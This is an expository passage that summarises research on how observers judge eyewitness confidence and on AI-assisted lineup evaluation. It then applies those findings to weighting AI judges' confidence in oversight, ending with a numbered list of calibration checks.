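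People who watch the witness choose may be better at judging whether the identification is accurate. *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* describes three small experiments in which lineup administrators assessed witnesses. In two, the identifications that administrators considered reliable were more often accurate than the others. In the third, administrators' ratings of witnesses' confidence were not significantly related to accuracy.

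The reason a witness gives can also distort how others interpret the witness's confidence. Dodson and Dobolyi (2017), in *Judging guilt and accuracy*, showed 300 people fair lineups with the witness's choice marked, and asked how likely the suspect was to be guilty. When highly confident witnesses gave no reason, the average answer was 79%. It was 82% when they said something like "I would never forget him", but 69% when they cited a visible feature, such as "I remember his chin".

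Observers can see that the chin is ordinary, but they can't inspect a feeling of recognition. The discount persisted when witnesses gave their confidence as a number, so misunderstood words don't fully explain it. It could matter in practice, because about 30% of witnesses in one set of 183 real cases mentioned a physical feature.

In 2024, Kelso and colleagues tested whether AI assistance removes this bias. According to Palo Alto University's *AI and Eyewitness Testimony*, 1,010 people rated identifications, some with an AI estimate of how likely the witness was to be right. The bias disappeared only among people who considered the AI very useful. This doesn't prove that trusting the AI removed the bias, because the experimenters did not control how useful people found the AI, and those who already agreed with its estimates may have rated it more useful.

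The identifications in that experiment were all correct, so it could not show whether AI helps people tell correct identifications from mistaken ones. A second experiment, in Kelso (2024), *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?*, tested this. People could tell them apart to some extent without help. AI assistance improved this ability when witnesses cited a feature or said they recognised the person, but not when they said only that he looked familiar.

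If the bias carries over to AI oversight, a reviewer might trust a judge who says "this program is definitely wrong" more than an equally confident judge who points to an ordinary-looking line of code. That would be a mistake, because somebody can test the line. Developers should still keep judges' own words alongside their ratings. Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson (2022), in *The language of accurate and inaccurate eyewitnesses*, found that verbal statements of confidence helped predict accuracy even when a numerical rating was available.

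### Checks before using confidence as a weight

Before using confidence as a weight, a developer should make the following checks, most of which need cases with known answers:

1. Measure how often verdicts at each level of confidence are right, and calculate the weight from that figure. Small samples call for cautious weights and a firm maximum. For example, 34 right verdicts out of 40 give a weight of 1.73, but the plausible range is 0.90 to 2.59.
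2. Examine the cases where the AI is wrong separately, because good overall figures may only reflect deference to a usually accurate model.
3. Count how often judges make the same mistake. Two judges who are each wrong 20% of the time should both be wrong in 4% of two-choice cases if their mistakes are independent. If both are wrong in 12%, their shared verdicts are right 86% of the time instead of 94%.
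4. Compare the weighted result with a plain majority vote and with the best single source, on cases that played no part in setting the weights. Use the same number of judges in each comparison. Shi and colleagues had to discard older ratings because extra votes on some questions had made unaided people look better than aided ones.
5. Have people check a random sample of the AI rater's confident verdicts, since routing would otherwise hide its confident mistakes.
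6. Repeat the measurements after changing the model, the help that judges receive or the judges themselves, and as judges gain practice.
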